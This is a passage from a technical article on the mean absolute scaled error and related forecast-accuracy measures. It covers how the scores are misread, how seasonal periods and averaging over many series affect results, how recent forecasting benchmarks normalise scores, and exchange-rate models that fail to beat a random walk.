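In the sales example, the seasonal naive forecast itself scores 1.5 with $m=4$, so a method 20% better than it would score 1.2. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, however, says that a value of 0.8 means a model is 20% better than the seasonal naive baseline. Many other descriptions also say that values below 1 beat the naive forecast. mlr3forecast's *mlr measures fcst.mase* does so, and PerMetrics' *MASE* has a similar sentence. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) takes a value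 above 1 to mean that a method is worse than the naive forecast.

The misreading ignores that the numerator and the denominator cover different periods and often different horizons. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook section, warns that errors on training data are not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors, usually because a fitted model adapts to its training data. Persistence has no parameters to fit, so it avoids that problem, but its one-step errors on old data can still be a poor guide to its errors over many steps on new data.

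The effect of the horizon is easy to calculate for a random walk whose steps follow a bell curve, because the typical error of persistence grows with the square root of the horizon. Over 12 steps, its expected MASE with $m=1$ is therefore about the average of the square roots of 1 to 12:

$$\frac{\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt{12}}{12}\approx 2.44.$$

| Steps forecast | Typical MASE of persistence on a random walk |
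|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 2.44 |
| 18 | 2.94 |
| 96 | 6.58 |

A method with a MASE of 1.8 over 12 steps would have errors 26% smaller than those of persistence. Someone who rejected every method scoring above 1 would discard it in favour of a worse forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a MASE over 4 steps also cannot be compared with one over 18. One remedy is to calculate the scale factor from naive forecasts on the training data, made as many steps ahead as the forecasts being scored. On a random walk, persistence would then typically score 1 again at every horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this remedy sound but complicated, and harder for readers to interpret.

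A method can also score below 1 and still be worse than persistence. In the sales series, persistence scores 0.67 with $m=1$, because it starts from a fourth quarter close to the yearly average, while the scale factor reflects the steep changes from quarter to quarter. A method scoring 0.8 would therefore be worse than persistence.

A forecast may beat persistence and still show little skill. If a series is pure noise around a constant mean, always forecasting the mean has a MASE of about 0.71, which beats persistence, even though this forecast is just climatology.

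### When the baseline is seasonal

A seasonal scale factor removes much of the mismatch in horizon. With monthly data and $m=12$, the seasonal naive forecast for each month of the coming year copies the value from 12 months earlier, and the scale factor also measures changes over 12 months. If the series behaves as it did in training, seasonal naive will score about 1 over the first year. If yearly changes are random and add up, its errors grow in the second year, and its expected score over an 18-month horizon is about 1.14.

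Series often behave differently after the training period. Yearly sales growth was exactly 2 in the training years but averaged 3 in year 4, so seasonal naive scored 1.5. Steady percentage growth also raises the score. If sales grow by 10% a year and the training period covers ten years, the change in the eleventh year is 1.56 times the average yearly change in training, so seasonal naive scores 1.56 even though the growth rate is constant. A straight-line trend does not have this effect, because the yearly changes stay the same size.

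Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate a sudden break with a series that changes just as the forecasts begin. The model they test has a MASE above 1 although its test errors are smaller than those of seasonal naive. For example, a ferry route's monthly passenger numbers might usually differ from last year's by 2,000, until a bridge opens and traffic drops by 20,000 a month. Seasonal naive then has a MASE of 10. A forecast that allows for the bridge and is wrong by 8,000 has a MASE of 4, although its error is 60% smaller than seasonal naive's.

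The MASE of seasonal naive varies widely in real data. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, studied forecasts up to 18 months ahead for 47,992 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using a seasonal scale factor. At each horizon, Catt sorted the series into ten equal groups by how much a series' current value reveals about its later values, as measured on the training data. The median MASE of seasonal naive was 0.84 in the least predictable group and 1.24 in the most predictable, while that of exponential smoothing fell from about 0.73 to 0.52.

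Catt attributes the rise in seasonal naive's score to the denominator, which is small for strongly seasonal series because they change little from year to year in training. This can only be part of the explanation, since the score would have stayed near 1 if the test errors had shrunk as much as the training errors. The most regular-looking series must have become less regular in the test period, perhaps because some of them had looked regular by luck. Seasonal naive scored well below 1 in some groups and well above it in others, so a score of 1 did not mean that a method had matched seasonal naive.

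### Reporting relative MAE beside the MASE

Relative MAE answers the question that many readers think the MASE answers. It divides the method's MAE by the baseline's MAE on the same test data, and one minus the result is the skill score. The scale factor cancels when one MASE is divided by another, so on a single series

$$\text{relative MAE}=\frac{\text{MASE of the method}}{\text{MASE of the baseline}}.$$

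For the candidate and seasonal naive, this ratio is 2.0/1.5, or 1.33, and it would be the same with $m=1$. So if a table of MASE values includes a row for the baseline, readers can compare the two on a single series from the table alone.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends relative MAE instead of MASE. Three of its four objections concern the training period. Researchers in this field often train the same model on different amounts of history, and the study fits one model to 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. If each version's scale factor comes from its own training data, the MASE values have different denominators. A model retrained every day on a moving window has a denominator that keeps changing, and a combination of models with different windows has no obvious denominator.

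These three problems disappear if the evaluator calculates one scale factor from one agreed stretch of data and uses it for every method. The idea behind the MASE doesn't require the scale factor to come from the data used to fit the model. The study's last objection is harder to answer. Electricity prices have sudden spikes, and if these occur in the training data but not in the test data, the MASE is lower than it would be if the two periods were swapped.

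The study's baseline is the price at the same hour one week earlier. The first of its neural networks improved on this baseline more in Germany, where its relative MAE was 0.40, than in the Nordic market, where it was 0.47. Its MAE was higher in Germany (3.60, against 1.95 in the Nordic market), but German prices were harder to forecast.

Relative MAE should accompany the MASE when someone claims that a method beats a baseline, when forecasts look many steps ahead with $m=1$, or when the series changed around the start of the test period. The MASE is safer when each series has only a few test forecasts, because the baseline's test error, which relative MAE divides by, may be close to zero by chance.

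### Choosing the seasonal period

Most evaluators take $m$ from a table based on how often the data are recorded. PerMetrics lists 1 for non-seasonal data, 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data, and Yohou suggests 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. Competitions fix the value in their rules so that every entrant has the same denominator. The M4 competition used 1 for yearly, weekly and daily series, 4 for quarterly, 12 for monthly and 24 for hourly.

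These conventions differ, especially for daily and weekly data. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses $m=52$ for seasonal data with at least one full cycle of 52 weeks, and the plain naive forecast otherwise. (Strictly, the series needs 53 observations to include one yearly change.) Under the M4 rules, the same series would have $m=1$. The two MASE values would have different baselines, so comparing them would be meaningless.

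The setting is also easy to forget, because both aeon and Yohou use $m=1$ unless the user changes it. Suppose a restaurant serves about 100 people on weekdays and 200 on weekend days, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting each day with the count from the same day last week gives an MAE of about 11. With $m=7$, this forecast has a MASE of 1.0. With $m=1$, the jumps into and out of each weekend raise the scale factor to about 37, so the same forecast has a MASE of 0.31.

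Using a seasonal $m$ for a series without seasonality can flatter a forecast just as much. On a monthly random walk, values a year apart typically differ by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times as much as successive values. With $m=12$, plain persistence over the next 12 months would therefore have a MASE of about 0.70. Choosing $m$ from a table based on frequency alone leads to this mistake for every monthly series without a seasonal pattern. Checking the autocorrelation of the training data at the seasonal lag before choosing $m$ avoids it, although an evaluator with thousands of series may prefer one simple rule.

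### Several seasons at once

The MASE uses only one seasonal period $m$, but hourly electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly patterns. Setting $m=24$ compares Saturday with Friday and Monday with Sunday, so the scale factor includes the change between working days and weekends. With $m=168$, the number of hours in a week, the scale factor accounts for both the daily and weekly patterns.

The yearly pattern is harder to include because it needs more than a year of training data and the same date last year falls on a different weekday. A period of 52 weeks (364 days, or 8,736 hours) keeps the weekdays aligned. But a value from a year ago may be out of date, so a longer period does not always make the naive forecast more accurate.

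*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* considers three baselines for a market with daily and weekly patterns: yesterday's price at the same hour, last week's price at the same hour, and a mixture that uses yesterday's price from Tuesday to Friday and last week's price from Saturday to Monday. The study prefers last week's price because it is simpler than the mixture and, unlike yesterday's price, captures the weekly pattern. An evaluator could divide forecast errors by the mixture's training error, as long as the report states that the result is not the standard MASE.

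### Short histories

A seasonal scale factor needs at least $m+1$ training values, and with only a few more it averages very few changes. A monthly series with two years of training data has 24 values but only 12 year-to-year changes. If the changes are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the standard error of their mean absolute value is about 22% of the true value. With five years of data there are 48 changes, and the standard error is about 11%.

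When the scale factor is estimated from only 12 changes, a method with a true MASE of 0.9 would appear to score 0.74 if the factor were one standard error too high, or 1.15 if it were that much too low. Successive months are often correlated, which makes the estimate even less certain.

This noise does not affect the ranking of methods on the same series, because they all have the same denominator. It does affect comparisons with the value 1 and with other series. With $m=1$, the same 24 values provide 23 changes, so the plain naive scale factor is steadier, but it estimates the wrong quantity for a strongly seasonal series.

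### Squared errors

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the counterpart of the MASE for squared errors:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac1n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_{T+i}-y_{T+i})^2}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}.$$

With $m=1$, the mean squared change in the sales series is 93.5, and its square root is 9.67. The candidate's RMSSE is 0.41, almost the same as its MASE, because its errors are all the same size. Persistence has an RMSSE of 0.83, compared with a MASE of 0.67, because squaring gives extra weight to its error of 14 in the third quarter. The median absolute scaled error reduces the influence of a single large miss by taking the median instead of the mean, and gives persistence a score of 0.52.

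The M5 competition, in which entrants forecast daily sales of retail products 28 days ahead, used the RMSSE with $m=1$. The main reason to choose it over the MASE for such data is that the MASE, like the MAE, favours forecasts of the median, which can be zero for items that often sell nothing. If an item sells 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 units in every five days, a constant forecast of 0 has a lower MASE than a constant forecast of the average, 2, but the average has the lower RMSSE. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended the MASE for items that often sell nothing, and it can always be calculated for them, but a shop that chose its forecasts by MASE might order nothing. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for series of this kind.

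The same caution about the value 1 applies to the RMSSE. On a random walk, persistence over 12 steps typically has an RMSSE of about 2.5.

### Quantiles and intervals

Probability forecasts often consist of quantiles, such as a level of sales that the forecaster expects demand to stay below 90% of the time. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores each one. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, it is

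$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

If the 90% quantile is 15 and sales are 17, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If sales are 13, the loss is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because a 90% quantile is supposed to be above the outcome most of the time.

The scaled quantile loss averages these losses over all levels and time steps and divides by the scale factor of the MASE. Evaluators commonly double the loss so that the median's loss equals its absolute error. If the median is the only quantile, the scaled quantile loss then equals the MASE. Suppose a forecaster gives 11, 13 and 15 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the first quarter of year 4, and sales are 17. The doubled losses are 1.2, 4.0 and 3.6, which average 2.93. Dividing by the seasonal scale factor of 2 gives 1.47.

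The same denominator can scale the interval score, which is the width of a prediction interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it. *Forecast Performance Metrics*, the documentation of an R package, gives this version with the seasonal naive scale factor. In the example, the 80% interval from 11 to 15 has a width of 4 and a penalty of 20, so its scaled score is (4 + 20)/2 = 12. Comparing this score with 1 is not meaningful, because the numerator is an interval score and the denominator is an average absolute error.

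*Forecasting Time Series*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, lists the MASE, the RMSSE and the scaled quantile loss. AutoGluon multiplies them by −1 so that higher is always better, which would turn the candidate's score of 0.42 into −0.42.

### Testing whether a difference in MASE is real

The Diebold–Mariano test relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many values approach a bell curve. The theorem requires the losses to have a finite mean and variance. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) argues that squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors meet this condition, but that percentage errors and errors divided by those of a random walk do not, because their denominators can come arbitrarily close to zero.

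Franses tested the argument by simulation. The outcome was five times one random variable plus five times another, plus a little noise. One model used only the first variable and the other used only the second, so the two were equally accurate. Franses fitted both to 1,000 observations, then made 1,000 one-step forecasts, refitting the models after each. He computed the test statistic with each of six losses and repeated the simulation 10,000 times to find its distribution. For squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors, the statistic followed the standard normal distribution. For the other three losses, its distribution was far from normal and also changed when Franses gave the two variables different means. An evaluator using the usual cut-off of about ±2 with those losses would not know how often the test wrongly found a difference in accuracy.

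This good behaviour of the MASE comes entirely from the absolute error. On one series, a test based on the MASE is identical to one based on the MAE, because scaling divides the average loss difference and its standard error by the same number, which cancels out of the test statistic. In the earlier example with ten forecasts, the average difference was −1 and the standard error 0.65, and dividing both by 9.64 leaves the statistic at −1.54.

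The simulation is also an unfavourable case for percentage errors, because its outcomes were centred on zero. For demand that always stays between 10 and 50, percentage errors are bounded if the forecasts are too, and the theorem applies. The symmetric percentage error in the simulation was divided by the absolute value of the sum of forecast and outcome, which can be close to zero when the two have opposite signs. The version that divides by the sum of their absolute values never exceeds 200%, so it has a finite mean and variance. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* therefore wrongly states that this bounded version has an undefined mean and infinite variance. Franses's warning does apply to temperatures, share returns and other series that can cross zero, for which the scaled error is safer.

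## Averaging scaled errors over many series, and the series that distort them

On a single series, the MASE ranks methods the same way the MAE does. It is meant for averaging errors over many series, where the result depends on the type of average and on a few unusual series.

Suppose series $i$ has $n_i$ forecasts, a test-period MAE of $\text{MAE}_i$ and a scale factor of $q_i$. Pooling all the scaled errors and averaging them gives

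$$\text{mean MASE}=\frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{q_i}.$$

Davydenko and Fildes point out that the pooled mean of scaled errors is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios, in which series with more forecasts get more weight. If a method has a MASE of 0.5 on a series with 12 forecasts and 2 on a series with 4, the pooled mean is 0.875, whereas weighting the two series equally gives 1.25.

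### Halving one error and doubling another

Davydenko and Fildes object to the arithmetic mean with an example. Suppose a method has half the naive forecast's error on one series and twice its error on another, with equally many forecasts on each. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the naive forecast. If we instead divide the naive forecast's error by the method's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the mean is again 1.25, so the naive forecast looks 25% worse than the method.

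This happens whenever the ratio differs between series, because the mean of a set of ratios multiplied by the mean of their inverses is at least 1. The two comparisons can therefore both exceed 1 but never both fall below it. Davydenko and Fildes call this a bias towards overrating the benchmark.

The geometric mean removes the contradiction. The square root of 0.5 × 2 is 1, whichever forecast is the baseline.

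The arithmetic mean can still be useful. Suppose the naive forecast has an error of 10 on both series, and the method has errors of 5 and 20. The method's total error is 25 and the naive forecast's is 20, so the ratio of the totals is 1.25, the same as the mean scaled error. A shop that loses the same amount of money for each unit of error should prefer the naive forecast. Swapping the roles changes the answer because dividing by the method's errors makes a unit of error count four times as much on the first series as on the second.

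Comparing two methods by their mean MASE avoids this reversal, because the scale factors come from the training data and are the same for both methods. The objection matters when someone averages the ratios of a method's error to a competitor's and treats an average of 1 as equal accuracy.

### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes propose the average relative MAE, which is a weighted geometric mean of the relative MAEs of the separate series:

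$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln\!\big(\text{MAE}_i^{\text{method}}/\text{MAE}_i^{\text{baseline}}\big)}{\sum_i n_i}\right).$$

A geometric mean of 0.90 means the method typically reduces the error by 10%. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1 when the weights are equal, because their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, cancel. If the weights are the numbers of forecasts, with 12 on the first series and 4 on the second, the average is 0.71.

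Taking logarithms also makes it safer to remove extreme series. A scaled error cannot be negative but has no upper limit, so removing the highest and lowest 5% of values lowers the mean. Logarithms of ratios spread more evenly in both directions, and Davydenko and Fildes recommend trimming them when they have heavy tails. In their experiments, removing anywhere from 2% to 10% worked well.

They tested the measure on the household-products company whose managers adjusted computer-generated sales forecasts. The data covered 412 products and 6,882 monthly observations, and all forecasts were made one month ahead.

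| Managers' adjustments | MASE before | MASE after | Gain in average relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4% |
| Downward | 0.95 | 0.70 | 29% |
| All | 0.96 | 0.90 | 10% |

For upward adjustments, the MASE showed no gain, but the average relative MAE showed a gain of 4%, statistically significant at the 5% level. Davydenko and Fildes attribute the discrepancy to the highly skewed distribution of the scaled errors. Both results can be true if the upward adjustments helped slightly on many products and did serious harm on a few. The 4% would then be the gain on a typical product, while the unchanged MASE would reflect the total scaled error. The test shows that the choice of average can change a conclusion about real forecasts, but not that the company would have been better off acting on the more favourable conclusion.

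The average relative MAE needs several forecasts for each series. With only one, it becomes the geometric mean of individual error ratios, which favours methods that are usually close but occasionally very wrong. Davydenko and Fildes consider this bias negligible in practice when each series has more than five forecasts.

### The weakness of the geometric mean

The geometric mean limits the influence of very large ratios but gives great influence to very small ones. Suppose a method's error is 10% larger than the baseline's on 99 of 100 series. The last series counts server failures and stays at zero all day. The method forecasts almost exactly zero, the baseline copies a spike from the previous week, and the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's is 0.0001. The geometric mean over all 100 series is 1.00, which doesn't show the method's larger errors on the other 99. The arithmetic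 mean is 1.09. If the method had forecast exactly zero on the last series, the geometric mean would be 0, regardless of the other ratios.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because one very large ratio can dominate it. If 99 ratios are 0.9 and one is 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 10.9, while the geometric mean is 0.97.

Evaluators can protect the geometric mean by clipping extreme ratios to a fixed range, as Armstrong and Collopy did. With a lower limit of 0.01, the server example gives 1.05 instead of 1.00. They can also use a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every ratio, takes the geometric mean and subtracts the constant. A shift of 1 gives 1.08. The result then depends on the evaluator's choice of limit or shift, and the ranking of methods may again depend on the baseline.

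Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, used a shifted geometric mean for BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 time series measured on computer systems. Many of these series stay constant for long periods and then spike, which can pull an ordinary geometric mean toward zero. The shifted mean was still inadequate for a small group of series, so they scored that group separately.

### How recent benchmarks combine the two

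The benchmark *fev-bench* uses both kinds of average. It contains 100 forecasting tasks, each with between one and 30,490 series. Within a task, it takes the arithmetic mean of the MASE over all series. It then divides each model's result by that of the seasonal naive forecast, clips the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and takes the geometric mean over the tasks. The skill score is 1 minus this mean:

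$$\text{skill}=1-\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=1}^{100}\ln\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{MASE}_r^{\text{model}}}{\text{MASE}_r^{\text{seasonal naive}}}\right)\right).$$

Every task has the same weight. If every series were weighted equally instead, the three tasks built from the M5 competition's retail data would have more than two thirds of the total weight.

The table shows some of the 21 published results. The last column applies the same formula to the scaled quantile loss, which scores probability forecasts.

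| Model | Skill on MASE | Skill on scaled quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| CatBoost (trained on each task) | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Combination of statistical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AutoETS (automatic exponential smoothing) | 2.3% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |
| Persistence | −16.7% | −45.4% |
| Drift | −18.1% | −45.8% |

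On average, 18 of the other 20 models had a lower MASE than the seasonal naive forecast, all except persistence and drift. Chronos-2's error was typically about a third smaller than the seasonal naive's. Its makers at Amazon also helped create the benchmark, but the gap to the baseline is large, and the ranking on the quantile loss hardly changed when every subject area had equal weight. Part of Chronos-2's advantage comes from information that the baseline ignores, such as planned promotions and weather. On 42 tasks with such information, its skill on the quantile loss was 47.0% when it used the information and 40.9% when it didn't.

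The AutoETS result shows that a few failures can affect even a clipped geometric mean. AutoETS won 33% of its comparisons with other models on the quantile loss, compared with about 20% for seasonal naive, yet its skill was −26.8%. A single task at the upper limit of 100 would raise the geometric mean over 100 tasks by only 4.7%, so AutoETS must have done badly on several tasks.

GIFT-Eval, another widely used benchmark, also judges models against seasonal naive. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows its convention, dividing a model's MASE on each variable by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data, then taking the geometric mean of the ratios. On a single series this ratio is the relative MAE, so a value of 1 means the model's MAE equals the baseline's.

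Published tables often label this normalised figure "MASE". If seasonal naive scores exactly 1.000 in a table, the figures are probably normalised. In the GIFT-Eval results that Cohen and colleagues reported in May 2025, their own model, Toto, scored 0.673 and AutoETS scored 1.088, so Toto's error was typically 33% below the baseline's and AutoETS's was typically 9% above it.

Even normalised scores are comparable only when they use the same baseline. In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) apply the GIFT-Eval convention to industrial data from nine sources, and persistence scores 1.217 overall. It scores 1 on five of the sources, where the researchers found no fixed cycle and set the seasonal period to 1, which makes seasonal naive the same as persistence. Persistence scores 2.05 on electricity use. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) adopt the skill score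 of *fev-bench* but use persistence as the baseline and a different error measure, so their best model's skill of 72.5% cannot be compared with Chronos-2's 35.5%.

Normalising a whole task also leaves some of the weighting problem in place. If a task has many series, its ratio equals

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{MASE}_i^{\text{model}}}{\sum_i \text{MASE}_i^{\text{naive}}}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{naive}}},\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{MASE}_i^{\text{naive}}}{\sum_j \text{MASE}_j^{\text{naive}}}.$$

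The ratio is a weighted average of the relative MAEs, and a series gets more weight the worse the baseline did on it compared with the training period. A few unusual series can therefore still determine the result for their task.

### Nearly constant histories

A series that hardly changed during training has a tiny scale factor. Suppose a product sold 5 units every week for two years, except for one week when it sold 6. Two of the 103 absolute weekly changes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the scale factor is 0.019. If sales then rise to 8 and the method still forecasts 5, the error of 3 units gives a MASE of about 155.

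If the shop's other 999 products each have a MASE of 0.8, this one product raises the mean from 0.80 to 0.95. It can also decide which of two methods has the lower mean. A method that forecast 6 would have a MASE of about 103 on this product. If the two methods were equal on every other product, its overall mean would be lower by 0.05, and it would still be very slightly lower if the method were 6% worse on all the others.

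Davydenko and Fildes expect such tiny denominators mainly in short series. *fev-bench* confirms that none of its tasks had the problem. Haugland and colleagues removed nearly constant measurements beforehand. In their offshore drilling data, for example, they dropped any measurement that took three or fewer distinct values or stayed flat more than 75% of the time.

Removing series is reasonable if the rule uses only the training data. In their oil-well data, however, Haugland and colleagues removed a time window if all its measurements stayed nearly flat through the end of the training data and the forecast period. Nobody could have applied that rule when making the forecast. Persistence is almost exactly right in such windows, so removing them probably makes the baseline look weaker than it would be in practice.

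### Level shifts

A sudden change of level can give a series far too much or far too little weight, depending on when it happens. In the earlier ferry example, a bridge opened just as the test period began, and the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 10, compared with 4 for a forecast that allowed for the bridge.

Suppose nine other routes are undisturbed, with a MASE of 1 for seasonal naive and 0.9 for the method. Over all ten routes, the mean MASE is 1.21 for the method and 1.90 for seasonal naive. Their ratio is 0.64, an apparent error reduction of 36%, although the method reduces errors by only 10% on nine of the ten routes. The average relative MAE is 0.83.

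If the bridge had opened two years before the end of a five-year training period, the effect would be reversed. The scale factor averages 48 year-on-year changes, and 12 of them would be 20,000 passengers instead of the usual 2,000. The average would rise from 2,000 to 6,500, cutting the MASE of every forecast for that route to less than a third of its value. The route would then add little to the mean MASE, even if its forecasts were poor.

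With a seasonal period of 1, the shift would enter the scale factor as only one large monthly change. The seasonal scale factor is therefore much more sensitive to a shift in the training data. Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating the scale factor only from data after the shift, if there is enough, and using the same stretch of data for every method.

### Slow sellers and the forecast of zero

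Many shops sell most of their products only now and then. Forecasting the median minimises the MASE, as it does the MAE, and the median is zero if a product sells on fewer than half of all days. Zero is then the constant forecast with the lowest MASE, whether the product sells one unit or fifty on the days it sells, because raising the forecast increases the error on more days than it reduces it.

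If a product sells one unit on a random share $p$ of days and nothing on the others, two successive days differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is therefore the expected scale factor with $m=1$. A forecast of zero has an MAE of $p$, and a forecast of the true average, $p$, has an MAE of $2p(1-p)$. Dividing by the scale factor gives a MASE of $1/(2(1-p))$ for the forecast of zero and 1 for the forecast of the true average.

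| Share of days with a sale | MASE, forecasting zero | MASE, forecasting the average | RMSSE, forecasting zero | RMSSE, forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 45% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

For a shop with thousands of such products, a forecast of no sales would have a much lower MASE than a forecast of the correct average.

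The RMSSE, which the M5 competition used in a weighted form, avoids this because squared error is lowest at the mean, and the mean is above zero if the product sells at all. The difference is small for very slow sellers, though. If a product sells one unit in 10% of periods and none in the others, a forecast of zero has an RMSSE only 5% higher than the best forecast.

Changing the time step can also help. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues note in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022) that if daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random purchases, the median is zero whenever average sales are below about 0.69 a day. A product averaging four units a week falls below that threshold, but its median weekly sales are 4, so judging weekly forecasts by the MASE would not push the shop towards ordering nothing. A shop that restocks every day still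 needs daily forecasts.

### The naive scaling trap

Even a perfect forecaster has larger relative errors on slow sellers than on fast ones. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean, so the typical random variation grows with the square root of average sales. A product that sells 100 times as much as another has about ten times the random variation, and so about a tenth of the relative error.

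The table gives the errors of an ideal forecast, which is the median calculated from the true average. The MASE values are for a seasonal period of 1 and a long history at the same average rate.

| Average daily sales | MAE | MAE as a share of average sales | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% | 0.71 |

Tichy and colleagues at the retail software company Blue Yonder use the term "naive scaling trap" for the mistake of reading such differences as differences in forecast quality. They consider an error of about 70% excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, and an error of 20% disappointing for one that sells 100.

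They used M5 sales data to demonstrate the problem. They constructed an artificial forecast for 853,720 combinations of product, store and day so that actual sales behaved like random Poisson draws around it. By design, the forecast was equally good in every department. In one food department, where products sold 2.45 units a day on average, the MAE was 0.90, or 37% of average sales. In a hobby department with average sales of 0.32, the MAE was 0.24, or 77% of average sales. A manager looking at the MAE would try to improve the food forecasts, and one looking at the relative error would try to improve the hobby forecasts, although neither needed improvement.

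The MASE varies much less in the table because its scale factor contains the same random variation as the test errors. Above about one sale a day, the ideal forecast scores close to 0.71 at any volume. The score falls for slower products because the ideal forecast becomes zero. A group of very slow sellers can therefore look easier to forecast than it is.

This problem mainly affects comparisons between products, departments or companies. When two methods forecast the same products, random variation affects both in much the same way, so the one with the lower error is usually better.

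To compare groups, Tichy and colleagues sort the forecasts into bands by predicted sales and compare the error in each band with what an ideal forecast would achieve there. They sort by predicted sales because sorting by actual sales would separate lucky days from unlucky ones and make a good forecast look biased. In the M5 example, the differences between departments disappeared within each band.

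The method depends on knowing how much variation is unavoidable. The Poisson distribution assumes that customers buy independently and take one unit each. This is roughly true in groceries. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, customers bought 87.5% of items singly. The assumption fails for bathroom tiles, which sell nothing on most days and then many at once. Even an ideal forecast for tiles would look poor by the Poisson standard, so the benchmark would need a wider distribution.

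## How often forecasting methods beat a simple baseline

Exchange rates are the best-known case in which forecasting models did worse than a forecast of no change. After major currencies began to float against the dollar in 1973, economists soon developed models that explained exchange rate movements by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. The models fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether they could also forecast.

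Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and an average of major currencies. They estimated each model on the data up to November 1976, forecast one to twelve months ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process. They also gave the models the actual future values of interest rates, incomes and the other explanatory variables, which a real forecaster would not have, so that a model could not fail merely because its inputs were hard to predict.

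In the main comparison, no economic model had a lower RMSE than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. The table shows a variant that uses price levels in place of money supplies, with RMSEs for twelve months ahead, roughly in percent.

| Dollar against | No change | Price levels only | With interest rates and expected inflation | With trade balances as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
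| Yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Average of currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The models' errors were 9% to 48% larger than those of a no-change forecast. A few other variants beat the no-change forecast for one currency at one horizon. Some combinations of two forecasts also beat it, but none did so for more than one exchange rate, as we would expect from luck.

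The no-change forecast was not a good one either, since it missed the yen by about 18% a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff doubted that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly. They attributed the success of the no-change forecast partly to the error in estimating a model's coefficients from only a few years of data.

### Forty years of exchange-rate models

Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published ratios of a model's RMSE to that of a random walk, which forecasts no change. The ratios had a mean of 1.042 and a standard deviation of 0.231. An arithmetic mean of ratios is biased in favor of the baseline. If the ratios follow a log-normal distribution, their geometric mean is about 1.02, so the typical model's RMSE was about 2% higher than the random walk's.

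Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates drift back to the level at which goods cost the same in both countries, had ratios about 7% lower than models based on money supplies. A 7% reduction from the overall average of 1.04 would give 0.97, a gain of 3% over no change. Ratios were also about 3% lower when one model was fitted to many countries, and about 2% lower for each extra year of horizon. Nonlinear models had ratios about 5% higher than linear ones. The date of the forecasts made no detectable difference over four decades of work.

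VoxEU's *Are exchange rates predictable?*, which summarises an earlier review, also favours linear models with few parameters, but it disagrees with Jackson and Magkonis about the best predictors. According to VoxEU, the clearest successes came from Taylor rules, which link a central bank's interest rate to inflation and economic output, and parity models typically failed at horizons under two to three years. Jackson and Magkonis found no advantage for Taylor rules and a clear one for parity, in data with an average horizon of 14 months. Because the two reviews cover much the same literature and still disagree, neither predictor can be relied on for the next forecast.

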